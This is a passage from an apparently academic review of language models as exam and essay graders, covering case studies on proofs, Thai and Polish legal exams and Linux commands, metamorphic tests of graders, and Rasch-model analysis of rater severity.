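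When a student skips a step, the grader has to infer whether the student knows it. A teaching assistant who has taught the course can assume so because the whole class has practised the step, but a model without that information has only the gap to go on. When a question has linked parts, the grader also has to judge how much of the later work is still sound after an early mistake. The model graded such work severely even though its input included the student's earlier parts, so missing context doesn't explain the severity. Its grading prompt, however, had no rule for errors that carry over.

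The prompt did say twice, the second time partly in capitals, that a student's answer didn't have to match the sample solution, but the model still sometimes penalised answers that didn't. Nagl reports a similar result from BenGER, a collection of German legal case solutions, where a model grader with a reference solution disagreed with people most about presentation and about results the writer had reached in a different way. German examination law forbids marking a defensible solution wrong or penalising an error again in the steps that depend on it. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested graders of legal answers on either rule.

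The proof study can't show whether the prompt or the model caused the severe grading and the penalties for skipped steps. It used one model and one grading prompt, and the assistants knew things about the course that the prompt left out. The model may have penalized skipped steps because the prompt didn't say that students could skip them. A mathematician from another university, working from the same text, might have marked those proofs down too. Or the model may be unable to distinguish routine steps from essential ones even when told the course's conventions. Separating these explanations would require adding the conventions to the prompt and grading the same proofs again, ideally with several models.

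They had earlier compared four prompts on other problems, but those prompts differed in other ways. For long proofs, the model agreed with a teaching assistant about solution quality 35% of the time when it had only the question, the rubric and the student's answer. Adding the instructor's solution raised agreement to 40%. Asking the model to explain its reasoning lowered it to 28%, and adding a marked example lowered it to 13%. On submissions that contained mistakes, none of the four prompts got above 26%. The samples were small, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The study used the prompt with the instructor's solution because it did best, although the solution may have encouraged the model to penalise other approaches.

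### Credit for knowledge the answer doesn't show

Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, studied how a model can arrive at a reasonable mark without following a teacher's reasoning. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an early open-weight model, and 12 written questions from middle school science tests, each with an analytic rubric written by experts. In one question, a girl drops red-coated sweets into cold, room-temperature and hot water, and students explain what happens to the particles of water and dye. The rubric required students to identify both kinds of particle and explain that they move faster in hotter water.

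The researchers asked the model to write its own analytic rubric for each question and found a notable gap between its rules and the experts' rules. Giving the model a holistic rubric helped to narrow the gap, but giving it marked student answers did not. Wu and colleagues found that these examples encouraged the model to take shortcuts by relying on superficial signs of a good answer. In the question about the sweets, for instance, a model could learn that good answers contain the word "faster", and then give credit to a student who wrote only that the colour spreads faster. The model's marks became more accurate when the researchers put the experts' analytic rubrics in the prompt.

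This is indirect evidence about how Mixtral reached its scores, because a model may not mark with the rubric it writes on request. Wu and colleagues also warn that a rubric can improve the marks without being correct. Their result is compatible with the later studies in which marked examples made newer models more accurate on computing exams and school essays, because those studies compared only the marks, not the reasons for them, and a shortcut can produce the right mark on most answers.

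Later work doesn't show that models generally give too much credit for explanations. *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if the claim, evidence and reasoning were all correct. The model's average rate of correct answers was within 3% of the human grader's on every question, and the model was less likely to call an answer completely correct. Requiring the grader to check the evidence and reasoning as well as the claim may have prevented general leniency. Because the study compared averages, based on 1,153 students for the model and 231 for the human, mistakes about individual students could have cancelled out.

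Automated grading failed much more seriously on a Polish legal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models sit the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment from a case description. The exam's committee marked the drafts out of 100, and a pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marked the same drafts using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The table gives the committee's mark first in each pair.

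| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1's draft | Claude 4 Sonnet's draft | Bielik's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 15 | 10, 18 | 1, 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 28 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 27 | 8, 27 | 4, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| Total (100) | 37, 88 | 30, 90 | 8, 85 |

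The committee failed all three drafts. It found that Claude's draft cited articles that don't exist, that GPT-4.1's draft dealt with a legal problem absent from the case, and that the draft by Bielik, a small Polish model, merely repeated provisions from the case description. GPT-4o gave each draft 28 of the 30 points for its use of the law. It over-marked the worst draft the most, by 77 points. Its totals were only five points apart, so they barely distinguished a nearly worthless judgment from the best of the three.

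GPT-4o's assessment of the language mostly matched the committee's, but Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o's comments on the substance dealt mainly with surface features. The drafts also looked sound to the committee at first, but it found the errors by reading more closely. GPT-4o appears to have treated the form of a legal argument as evidence of legal understanding, even though the correct analysis was available for comparison.

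The case covers only three drafts and one older model. Because language models wrote the drafts, it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have marked a human candidate who wrote awkwardly but knew the law. The paper also contradicts itself about the committee's objections, criticising Claude's draft for naming one judge instead of three and GPT-4.1's for naming several when the case required one. Still, gaps of 51 to 77 points are far too large to be ordinary differences between markers.

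### One answer, three marks

In the Polish case, a single committee decided what counted as sound law. In a study of the Thai bar exam, qualified examiners disagreed about how much understanding an answer showed. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers, written by five candidates in response to three questions. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference solution and the candidate's answer. The examiners didn't know that one of the five candidates was a language model.

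One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette hadn't yet published it. Two of the old directors then ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Students had to decide whether the seller could demand payment from the company. In the reference solution, the seller can, because Section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acts in good faith and doesn't know that the directors have lost their authority.

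The candidate whose answer most divided the examiners reached the right conclusion on this part and on a second one. The candidate argued that nobody could assume outsiders knew about the new directors before the gazette published the change, and that buying refrigerators was part of the company's normal business, so the law protected the seller. The candidate never mentioned Section 1023/1.

The regulation gives the following scores when the conclusion is right.

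| Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

The rubric doesn't cover answers that reason sensibly but leave out the decisive section. Examiner A gave one such answer a 1 because the candidate hadn't set out the good-faith exception. Examiner B gave it a 7 because the exception was implicit in the argument, and Examiner C gave it an 8.

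All three saw the same omission but disagreed about what it showed. B thought the candidate knew the rule and failed to name it. A thought the candidate may only have sensed that the seller deserved protection, and that a lawyer has to know which rule provides it. Both readings fit the regulation. The answer alone can't show what the candidate knew, since someone who had forgotten the section number and someone who had never learned the rule could both have written it.

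A differed most from B and C on the three answers that reached the right conclusion without properly using Section 1023/1. A averaged 1.3 on these answers, while B and C averaged 6.7 and 7.2. On the 12 answers that didn't raise this problem, A averaged 5.5, compared with 6.25 for B and 6.1 for C. Adjusting for A's general severity would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

The graders may also have credited the candidate with a citation that isn't in the answer. A's comment says that the candidate relied on Section 1023, the general rule about registered changes, and the comments from three of the models also mention that section. But in the English translation, the candidate names only Section 66, on a company's purposes. The graders may have recognised Section 1023 from the argument about publication.

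### What became of the minority reading

Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro in more detail than the other models. The three models gave this answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5 respectively. All three flagged the missing Section 1023/1 and rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that none of the examiners had chosen.

The researchers averaged each of the 26 models' scores on the three disputed answers. They counted a model as close to B and C if its average was at least 5, and as close to A if its average was at most 3. Twenty-two models were close to B and C, three were in between, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, was close to A. The 22 included large and small models from many companies. Sixteen averaged between 6 and 8, the range of scores that B and C had given. Four were slightly below that range and two slightly above.

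No model consistently reproduced A's reading. Nano came closest, with an average of 2.3. It gave two of the disputed answers 1 and 0.5, but it gave 5.5 to the answer A had marked so strictly, and its marks across all 15 answers had little relation to A's. The middle group doesn't represent a coherent third reading either. Claude Haiku 4.5 is in that group with an average of 4.8, but it gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5.

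The three models studied in detail also agreed with one another more than the examiners did. The models scored 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha and the examiners 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Without the three disputed answers, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73. Most of the models' apparent advantage in consistency therefore came from those three answers, where none of the models followed A's reading.

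The usual ways of checking a model wouldn't reveal this. The average of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, so a model that gives 5.5 looks almost perfect when compared with the average mark, although it is at least 1.5 marks from every examiner. Its mark also falls within the examiners' range. A developer who chooses the model that agrees best with the average mark will tend to reject any model that marks like A, because B and C outnumber A on the panel.

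Whether that is a loss depends on what the exam is for. If the bar council thinks B and C are right, it should want graders who follow them, but nobody made that decision here. The examiners hadn't discussed their standards with one another before marking, and the researchers deliberately left it that way because a discussion might have removed the differences they wanted to study. With only three examiners and three disputed answers, it's also hard to say how common A's view is among Thai examiners.

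### Equal marks for opposite reasons

Graders can give the same mark while disagreeing about what a candidate understood. Another Thai question asked whom a supplier could sue after one of three business partners bought chicken against the others' wishes. Examiner B, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave one answer a 4. B commented that the candidate understood part of the law but reached the wrong conclusion. The two models graded the conclusion as right and the reasoning as weak. The regulation allows 2 to 4 points for a wrong conclusion with good reasoning and 2 to 5 for a right one with somewhat acceptable reasoning, so either reading could lead to a 4.

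Agreement statistics would count this as a success, but a candidate who asked for an explanation would get different answers. The examiner would fault the conclusion, and the models would fault the argument. GPT-5.4 Pro also accepted the conclusion and gave 5.5, while Examiner C agreed with B that it was wrong and gave 3. According to its comment, Claude read the conclusion as close enough to the reference solution, a kind of generous reading that the model in the proof study failed to give.

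GPT-5.4 Mini went further, giving the three disputed refrigerator answers 8, 8 and 7.5, scores that the regulation reserves for good reasoning. In its comments, it regularly marked the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, then gave the high score because the conclusion was right. Under the regulation, a right conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1, less than a wrong conclusion with good reasoning. This rule was in Mini's prompt, so the over-marking wasn't due to a gap in the rubric.

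### What another sentence could change

A study of a Linux exam shows how much written guidance can help when instructors know which mistakes to expect. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) had three instructors and four models mark 1,200 short answers from second-year students. The students typed commands, and small slips can make it hard to tell what they knew. Suppose a student has to find every text file in a folder and writes `find . -name *.txt`, leaving out the quotation marks around `*.txt`. Whether the command works depends on what else is in the folder. The student may have forgotten the quotation marks or may not know what they do.

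Both of the study's prompts included an instruction for the model to give partial credit only if the answer showed understanding of the concept despite minor errors. One prompt also included a rubric that the instructors had refined over several terms. The rubric listed accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each mistake.

| Model | Mean absolute error without the rubric | With the rubric | Signed error without the rubric | With the rubric |
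|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.144 | 0.100 | −0.057 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.165 | 0.124 | −0.070 | −0.039 |
| GLM 5 | 0.170 | 0.126 | −0.093 | −0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.184 | 0.132 | −0.070 | −0.016 |

Questions were worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. All four models had under-marked the students, and the rubric reduced both the under-marking and the overall error. With the general sentence about understanding, each model had to infer what a mistake revealed about the student. The list of deductions removed the need for that inference for the mistakes it covered. Habibullah and colleagues tested an instruction that forbids partial credit, which also removes the need for the inference but ignores what the student got right.

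The rubric didn't bring the models up to the human baseline. The instructors' marks differed from one another by an average of 0.028 points, less than a third of Gemini's error. Agreement was worse on more complex commands. Claude gave about half marks to 90 answers without the rubric and 181 with it, while the instructors did so for 133. According to the paper's text, only the longer prompt contained the correct answer, but both printed prompts have a place for it. If the text is right, part of the improvement could come from the answer rather than the list of mistakes.

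In the proof course, a similar list might help with skipped steps. The instructor could list the results from the lectures and say that students may use any of them without proof. A rule for errors that carry over would take another sentence or two. These additions would give the model knowledge that the assistants already had. The list would help less with a step that isn't on it, because the model would have to judge whether that step was just as routine.

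The missing statute is an even better candidate for an added sentence. The three models studied in detail had already detected the omission and lacked only a rule for how heavily to penalize it. The bar council could say that a candidate who explains the good-faith exception without naming Section 1023/1 can still earn 7 or 8, or that such an answer can earn no more than 1. The models would probably apply either rule fairly well, though the study didn't test this. Someone with authority would first have to choose the rule, and a grader would still have to judge whether a vague sentence about protecting the seller counts as an explanation.

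Adding an instruction seems less likely to help where the prompt already contained the rule. The proof prompt allowed students to use other methods, and GPT-5.4 Mini's prompt required good reasoning for a high score. A more capable model might follow these instructions better, or the prompt could include a graded proof that uses an unusual method.

Grading the Polish drafts correctly would have required more legal knowledge. The criteria already covered whether the cited laws existed and applied to the case. A one-sentence rule that any fundamental error means failure could also have been added, but a grader that awards 28 out of 30 for the use of the law probably wouldn't detect such an error. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether the rule would have caught these drafts. Giving the model the full text of the cited articles might help it find invented ones, but deciding whether a real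 article fits the facts takes legal judgement.

Some judgements about understanding depend on knowing the student. A teaching assistant may know that a student has used the skipped step correctly for weeks, or might ask her about it in the next class. A prompt could include her earlier work, but that work would have to show what she understood at the time of the exam. In an anonymous exam like the Thai one, the examiners don't have this information either, so they, like the model, have to infer what the candidate knew from the answer.

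## Tests that change the rubric or the answer and watch the mark

An examiner and a model can give an answer the same mark for different reasons, so perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the model had used the rubric. A more direct check is to change one thing in the rubric or the answer, have the model mark it again, and see whether the mark changes when it should. If a teacher deletes the sentence that earned a mark and the mark stays, the model was giving credit for something else. This check needs few human marks, and often none, because the teacher compares the model's marks with one another.

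Software engineers call the method metamorphic testing. They use it when nobody knows a program's correct output in advance, but a certain change to the input should have a predictable effect on the output. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, trace it to 1998 and describe how researchers have adapted it to model graders.

### Four changes to one criterion

Suppose a chemistry question asks what happens when magnesium goes into warm acid instead of cold, and one mark is for an answer that "explains why the rate rises". A student writes: "The particles in warm acid move faster, so they hit the magnesium more often and harder. The reaction speeds up." The model marks the criterion as met. The table shows four kinds of change, all invented for this example.

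| Test | Change | Correct verdict | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the criterion | Criterion: "does not explain why the rate rises" | Switches to "not met" | The model is judging whether the answer is good, not what the criterion asks |
| Reword or reorder the rubric | Criterion: "gives a reason for the increase in rate", or the same words moved to the end of the list | Stays "met" | The mark depends on wording or position |
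| Remove credited content | Answer: "The reaction speeds up in warm acid." | Switches to "not met" | The model credits the conclusion, or fills in the explanation itself |
| Change style, length or spelling | Answer: "partickles go quicker when its warm so they bash the magnesium more and harder, so it speeds up" | Stays "met" | The model is marking something outside the criterion |

For reversal and removal, the failure rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict stays the same, while for rewording and changes of style, it is the share in which the verdict changes. The removal test should start from answers that the model has marked as meeting the criterion, since the others have nothing to remove.

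A teacher needs both sorts of test, because a program that answers "met" every time passes all the rewording and style tests but fails all the removals and reversals. A program that tosses a coin fails about half the pairs in every test, so a failure rate near 50% is as bad as guessing.

Models also change some marks when the prompt stays the same. If 10% of verdicts switch when the model marks the same answers again, and 12% switch after a rewording, the new wording probably accounts for only about two percentage points. The teacher therefore has to include some pairs in which the prompt is the same both times.

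The expected result depends on the criterion. Spelling errors shouldn't change the mark for "explains why the rate rises", but they should lower the mark on a spelling test. In Ludwick and Hsiao's example, adding relevant detail to an answer should lower its score for concision and may raise its score for coverage.

### Reversing the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a reversal test on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations and took responses from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Mistral-7B rewrote a criterion for each conversation so that it required the opposite. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged the same response against both versions.

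| Verdicts on the two versions | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The verdict did not follow the reversed criterion in 83.2% of pairs for Gemma's responses and 67.8% for Llama's, both higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

In almost all of these failures, the grader marked both versions "not met", and it may have been right in some of them. "Advises the patient to stop the drug" and "advises the patient to keep taking the drug" are opposites, but a response that never mentions the drug meets neither. Only a strict negation, such as "does not advise the patient to stop the drug", guarantees that exactly one version is met. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed, but both opposites and strict negations would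 pass that check. Only the very few pairs marked "met" twice are certain to be failures under either kind of reversal.

A second experiment in the same study avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and reversing the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen judged both. Qwen got both right in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave the two responses the same verdict. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, so Qwen did only a little better than chance. Some of the errors may be due to Mistral, whose "satisfying" responses may not always have satisfied the criterion.

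Bagaria and colleagues write that limited model capacity doesn't explain their findings. They tested only one grader, though, a small open-weight model from 2024. The results are a good reason not to mark medical answers with that model, but they are weak evidence about the graders most universities would use now.

The closest test of stronger graders reverses the numbering of the scale and leaves the criterion alone. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues gave seven models a rubric in which 5 meant excellent and another in which 1 did. If $s$ is a score on the reversed five-point scale, $6-s$ is the equivalent score on the normal one, and a model that follows the rubric should give equivalent scores both times. Kim and colleagues also had each model mark twice with the normal rubric, and subtracted to find how much disagreement the reversal added:

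$$\Delta = (\text{agreement on repeating}) - (\text{agreement after reversal}).$$

On news summaries, GPT-5.4 repeated its own score 86% of the time and gave the equivalent score after reversal 82% of the time, a drop of about 4 percentage points. The drop was 17 points for Gemma 4 31B, which repeated its own score 98% of the time, and 25 points for GPT-4o-mini. Without the repeats, Gemma would have looked almost as reliable as GPT-5.4, because both gave equivalent scores after reversal in just over 80% of cases. GPT-5.4 had a larger drop, about 15 points, on chatbot replies marked from 1 to 10.

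Of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, 30 lost more than two points when the scale was reversed. Strong models evidently still have some tendency to treat high numbers as good, but GPT-5.4 followed the reversed scale most of the time. Averaging the scores from the two scale directions brought the models slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. These results don't show how GPT-5.4 would handle a reversed criterion, which changes what the model has to look for.

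A reversed criterion may also be hard for strong models because it can require them to reward something they would normally consider bad. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required output in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because the user had written in English, applying a general norm about matching the user's language instead of the rubric. A reversed medical criterion could easily create the same conflict.

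Models can also misapply negated rules. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean customer support dialogues, reports that one model correctly described the relevant behaviour but then applied a negated rule the wrong way round, so its verdict was wrong. A teacher who runs a reversal test could therefore include a version without "not", such as "leaves the rise in rate unexplained". If the model fails only on the version with "not", it has probably misread the negation, and the original criterion may be fine.

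### Rewording and reordering the rubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested a rubric in its original form, with its order reversed, and in paraphrase. GPT-4o-mini used these versions to mark American school essays, essays by learners of English, summaries, and short texts generated from structured data. The test sets ranged from 611 to 7,421 texts.

The RULERS paper compares its own system with several ways of prompting the model. In RULERS, a model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the software reuses that checklist unchanged for every text. The grader gives each item 0, 1 or 2 and backs up its judgements with quotations, which the software checks against the text. A final step uses 200 human-marked examples to adjust the scores to the human scale.

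RULERS kept a fairly steady kappa across the three versions, while methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric tended to shift more. The difference was smaller for texts generated from data, where the rubric was already short and clear. RULERS also agreed better with people on the school essays, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.46 when GPT-4o-mini simply read the rubric and gave a score. Adjusting those scores to the human scale in the same way raised their kappa to 0.54, so calibration alone accounts for about a third of the gain.

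A steady kappa doesn't prove that a grader's marks are stable. The two invented graders of the puddle question both had a kappa of 0.6, yet they gave different marks to all five students. If a reworded rubric turned the first grader into the second, kappa would still be 0.6. Calibration could also hide a change. If a paraphrase makes the model one mark stricter, calibrating with that paraphrase adds the mark back. Comparing individual marks before calibration and counting how many change would catch both problems without needing human marks.

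The paraphrases also have to mean the same as the original. In Hong and colleagues' example, the top level of a clarity criterion describes "the explanation" as crystal clear and completely logical, while the paraphrase describes "the writing" as showing distinct clarity and flawless reasoning. A student who explains an idea clearly in clumsy prose might deserve the top level under the original but not under the paraphrase. A model that changed its mark because of this difference would be following the rubric, but the test would count the change as instability.

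### Removing what earned the credit

The most extreme way to remove credited content is to remove the whole answer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced students' answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of short science answers, with fixed pieces of text, including the single word "solution". The grader was Qwen 2.5-72B, a much larger relative of the HealthBench grader, and its prompt contained the question and a reference answer.

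The model gave credit to the answer "solution" 9.6% of the time, marking it fully correct in 4.6% of cases and partly correct in 5%. On a question about the masses of the solutions in two cups, the model praised the student for correctly explaining that the masses would be equal because the concentrations were equal. The student's answer contained no such explanation, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the model had rebuilt it from the question and the reference answer.

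A reference solution helps a model avoid its own mistakes, but it can also supply knowledge that the student never showed. A one-word answer should be the easiest to reject. When a student has the right conclusion and lacks only the explanation, as in "The reaction speeds up in warm acid", the model has more to build on and may well fill in the explanation more often. Deng and colleagues didn't test such partial deletions.

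If the grading prompt asks for the words that earned each mark, as the puddle prompt did, a teacher can easily test whether the marks depend on those words. She deletes the quoted words and has the model mark the answer again. If the model still awards the mark, either the student made the same point elsewhere or the quotation wasn't the real basis for the mark. With an analytic rubric, she can also check whether the deletion lowers marks on other criteria, which it normally shouldn't. If an answer also loses the mark for a correct equation when she deletes the explanation, the model's overall assessment of the answer is affecting its marks on individual criteria.

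### Changing style, length and spelling

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test they studied. Students read about a situation at work or university, such as two friends arguing over how to run a group project, and write how they would respond. The test assesses skills such as collaboration, so spelling and sophisticated prose shouldn't affect the score. GPT-5 models identify features of each answer, and a regression turns those features into a score from 1 to 5.

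The researchers took 545 answers from 318 students, altered them in various ways and scored them again. The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the average change in score divided by the typical spread of scores. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Change to the answers | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
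| Added sentence naming the skill assessed | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added sentence restating the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered at random | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at about a first-year university level | 3.22 | 0.10 |

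Repeating the whole answer lowered the score slightly, whereas in earlier work on a different automated system, doing so had raised the score by almost a full point on a six-point scale. Misspellings had little effect until about a third of the characters were wrong, by which point a person would struggle to read the answer.

The effect of reading level is less clear. The simplest versions scored 0.33 points lower than the most sophisticated ones, but they were also shorter, averaging 42 words compared with 54 in the originals. The model that simplified them may have cut some content along with the long words. The stock sentence also has some relevant content, since it promises to be respectful and non-judgmental in a question about conflict.

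Individual scores can also change when Cohen's d is near zero, because rises and falls cancel out, as they do in the signed error. A teacher who wants to know how many students a change affects needs the failure rate.

A system can pass style tests because it reacts to very little, so Walsh and Ivan also swapped answers between questions, which removes the relevant content but keeps the style. Average scores fell to 1.69 for answers moved to a question about a different skill and to 2.38 for answers moved to another question about the same skill, so the system clearly reacts to content. But only 13% of the same-skill answers got the minimum score of 1, so a strong account of collaboration seems to earn some credit even when it was written for a different question.

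These results come from one scoring system, which was designed to ignore writing quality. On the British psychology assignments, models gave higher marks to work with more complex sentences. That was a correlation, and rewriting the same assignments at two reading levels would test whether the complex sentences caused the higher marks.

Deng and colleagues also changed the wording of students' answers, using software that inserts typing errors, extra words and synonyms. Paraphrases made little difference to Qwen's accuracy, typing errors reduced it, and synonyms reduced it most. But part of the drop from synonyms was due to the software, which sometimes changed an answer's meaning. It turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", and the model rightly marked the new answer wrong. In another case, the substitutions garbled a sentence about minerals so badly that a human marker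 might have failed it too.

### A ready-made set of tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND that saves testers from writing hundreds of changed answers by hand. The user supplies the rubric, the grading prompt and some sample answers. One model writes the changed answers and another checks them. A person can accept, edit or reject each one before it goes to the grader.

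The software changes only the answers, so it covers at most two of the four kinds of change. It can paraphrase an answer, lengthen or shorten it, rewrite it to clearly violate the rubric, or change only its layout by adding blank lines, spaces or indentation. It also submits identical answers repeatedly to measure random variation, and writes new answers aimed at each level of the scale.

The researchers ran the tests on four graders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the tests on school essays used ten essays, each marked from 1 to 6. The table gives the pass rates, averaged over the four graders.

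| Test on school essays | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Extra blank lines between paragraphs | 35% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 53% |
| Extra indentation | 40% |
| Paraphrased | 60% |
| Made longer | 43% |
| Made shorter | 48% |
| Unchanged, marked repeatedly | 38% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs graders more than paraphrasing does. The essay results give little support for this, because the graders passed only 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and extra blank lines barely lowered that rate. With ten essays, one grader's pass rate of 50% is also compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%.

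The low figures are hard to interpret because of how the software counts passes. A grader generally passes when its mark for the changed essay matches a target mark. If a human marker set that target, a model that always marks one point too low will fail every layout test, even if changing the layout never changes its mark. To isolate the effect of the change, the software would have to compare the grader's marks for the original and changed essays.

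The test in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers to violate the rubric is closer to a removal test. On two sets of chatbot replies to dangerous requests, the graders reached the expected verdict 50% and 63% of the time on average. These are poor results for fairly capable models, though GPT-4o-mini may have made some violations too subtle or too slight.

A prompt writer can keep a set of changed answers and have them graded again after every revision of the rubric, as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code.

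### Faulty tests and consistent graders with the wrong standard

A generated change often doesn't match its label. Ludwick and Hsiao estimated how often this happens by running the RAND software without human review, alongside their own system, SANE, which designs new tests for each criterion. Three runs of GPT-5.2 voted on whether each test suited the criterion, whether the new text made the intended change, and whether the expected result still applied. Only 61% of the potential test cases from the RAND software and 57% of those from SANE met all three conditions. A model made these judgements, so the true rates could be higher or lower, but someone has to read the changed answers before trusting a failure rate. Checking that fifty pairs of answers mean the same is still much quicker than having two people mark several hundred scripts.

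Even a sound test doesn't show what caused a failure. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software testing, where a failed test points to a particular piece of code. When a model fails, the cause may be a sentence in the prompt or something the model learned in training, and the prompt writer can only try another wording and test again.

Passing also doesn't prove that a grader shares the human standard. A model that marked like the strict Thai bar examiner and one that marked like the two generous examiners could both pass all four kinds of test, because each would react to the right changes and ignore the rest. The tests can't show which model the bar council would want.

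Ludwick and Hsiao measured how far test results track human judgement. They ranked 11 models by how often each passed tests of one criterion, whether a summary is faithful to its source, and then by how well each model's scores matched human labels on other summaries. With the RAND software's general tests, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.10). With tests that SANE had designed for that criterion, the correlation was 0.85. Tests written for a particular criterion can apparently help a teacher choose between models, at least on a question as factual as faithfulness. She still needs marks from people to judge how many marks a half-finished explanation deserves.

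## Statistical studies that treat the model as one more rater

A teacher who has marks from several people and a model can also look for patterns in the marks. Education researchers have done this with human markers for decades. They call anyone who gives marks a rater, and they try to separate a rater's general severity from an unusual reading of particular criteria and from random variation. This can help a prompt writer decide what to change. If a model is equally severe on every criterion, adding a constant to its marks may be enough. If it is severe only on grammar, the rubric's description of grammar is worth checking. If its marks change from run to run, rewording probably won't help.

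### Severity in log-odds

The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model of how likely a rater is to give one mark instead of the next one up. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this form:

$$\log\frac{P_{c+1}}{P_c} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

$P_c$ is the probability that the rater gives mark $c$, and $P_{c+1}$ is the probability of the next mark up. The quality of the work is $\theta$, the rater's severity is $\rho$, and the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion is $\delta$. The difficulty of the step from $c$ to $c+1$ is $\tau_c$, since a 5 may be much harder to get than a 4. A computer estimates all of these together from the marks. Raters need to mark some of the same work, because otherwise a harsh rater looks the same as one who was given weak essays.

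Suppose an essay has $\theta = 1$, the criterion has $\delta = 0.5$, and the step from 3 to 4 has $\tau_3 = 0.5$. For a teacher with severity 0, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0, so she is equally likely to give either mark. For a model with severity 1, the log-odds are −1 and the odds are $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so when the model gives one of these two marks, it gives a 4 in 27% of cases.

The same gap in severity lowers some students' marks more than others'. On a scale from 1 to 5 with steps at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the essay's average mark would be 3.46 from the teacher and 2.54 from the model. For an excellent essay with $\theta = 3.5$, the averages would be 4.79 and 4.48. The gap shrinks because both raters would often give the excellent essay a 5, the highest mark. Comparing raw averages could therefore suggest that the model treats strong and weak students differently, even though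 its severity is constant.

### When severity depends on the criterion

The formula treats a rater as equally severe on every criterion. Researchers can test this assumption by subtracting an interaction term, $\gamma_{rd}$, for each combination of rater $r$ and criterion $d$. Suppose a model has a general severity of 0.5, with $\gamma = 0.8$ for grammar and $\gamma = -0.8$ for content. It is then 1.3 harsher on grammar and 0.3 more lenient on content than a teacher whose severity is 0 on both. Correcting for its general severity would leave it 0.8 too harsh on grammar and make it 0.8 too lenient on content.

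General strictness lowers the log-odds by the same amount on every criterion, so it can't produce an interaction. The cause must be specific to the criterion. The obvious explanation is that the model and the teacher read the criterion differently, but there are others. For example, a model that receives an essay as plain text may mark presentation oddly because the layout is missing.

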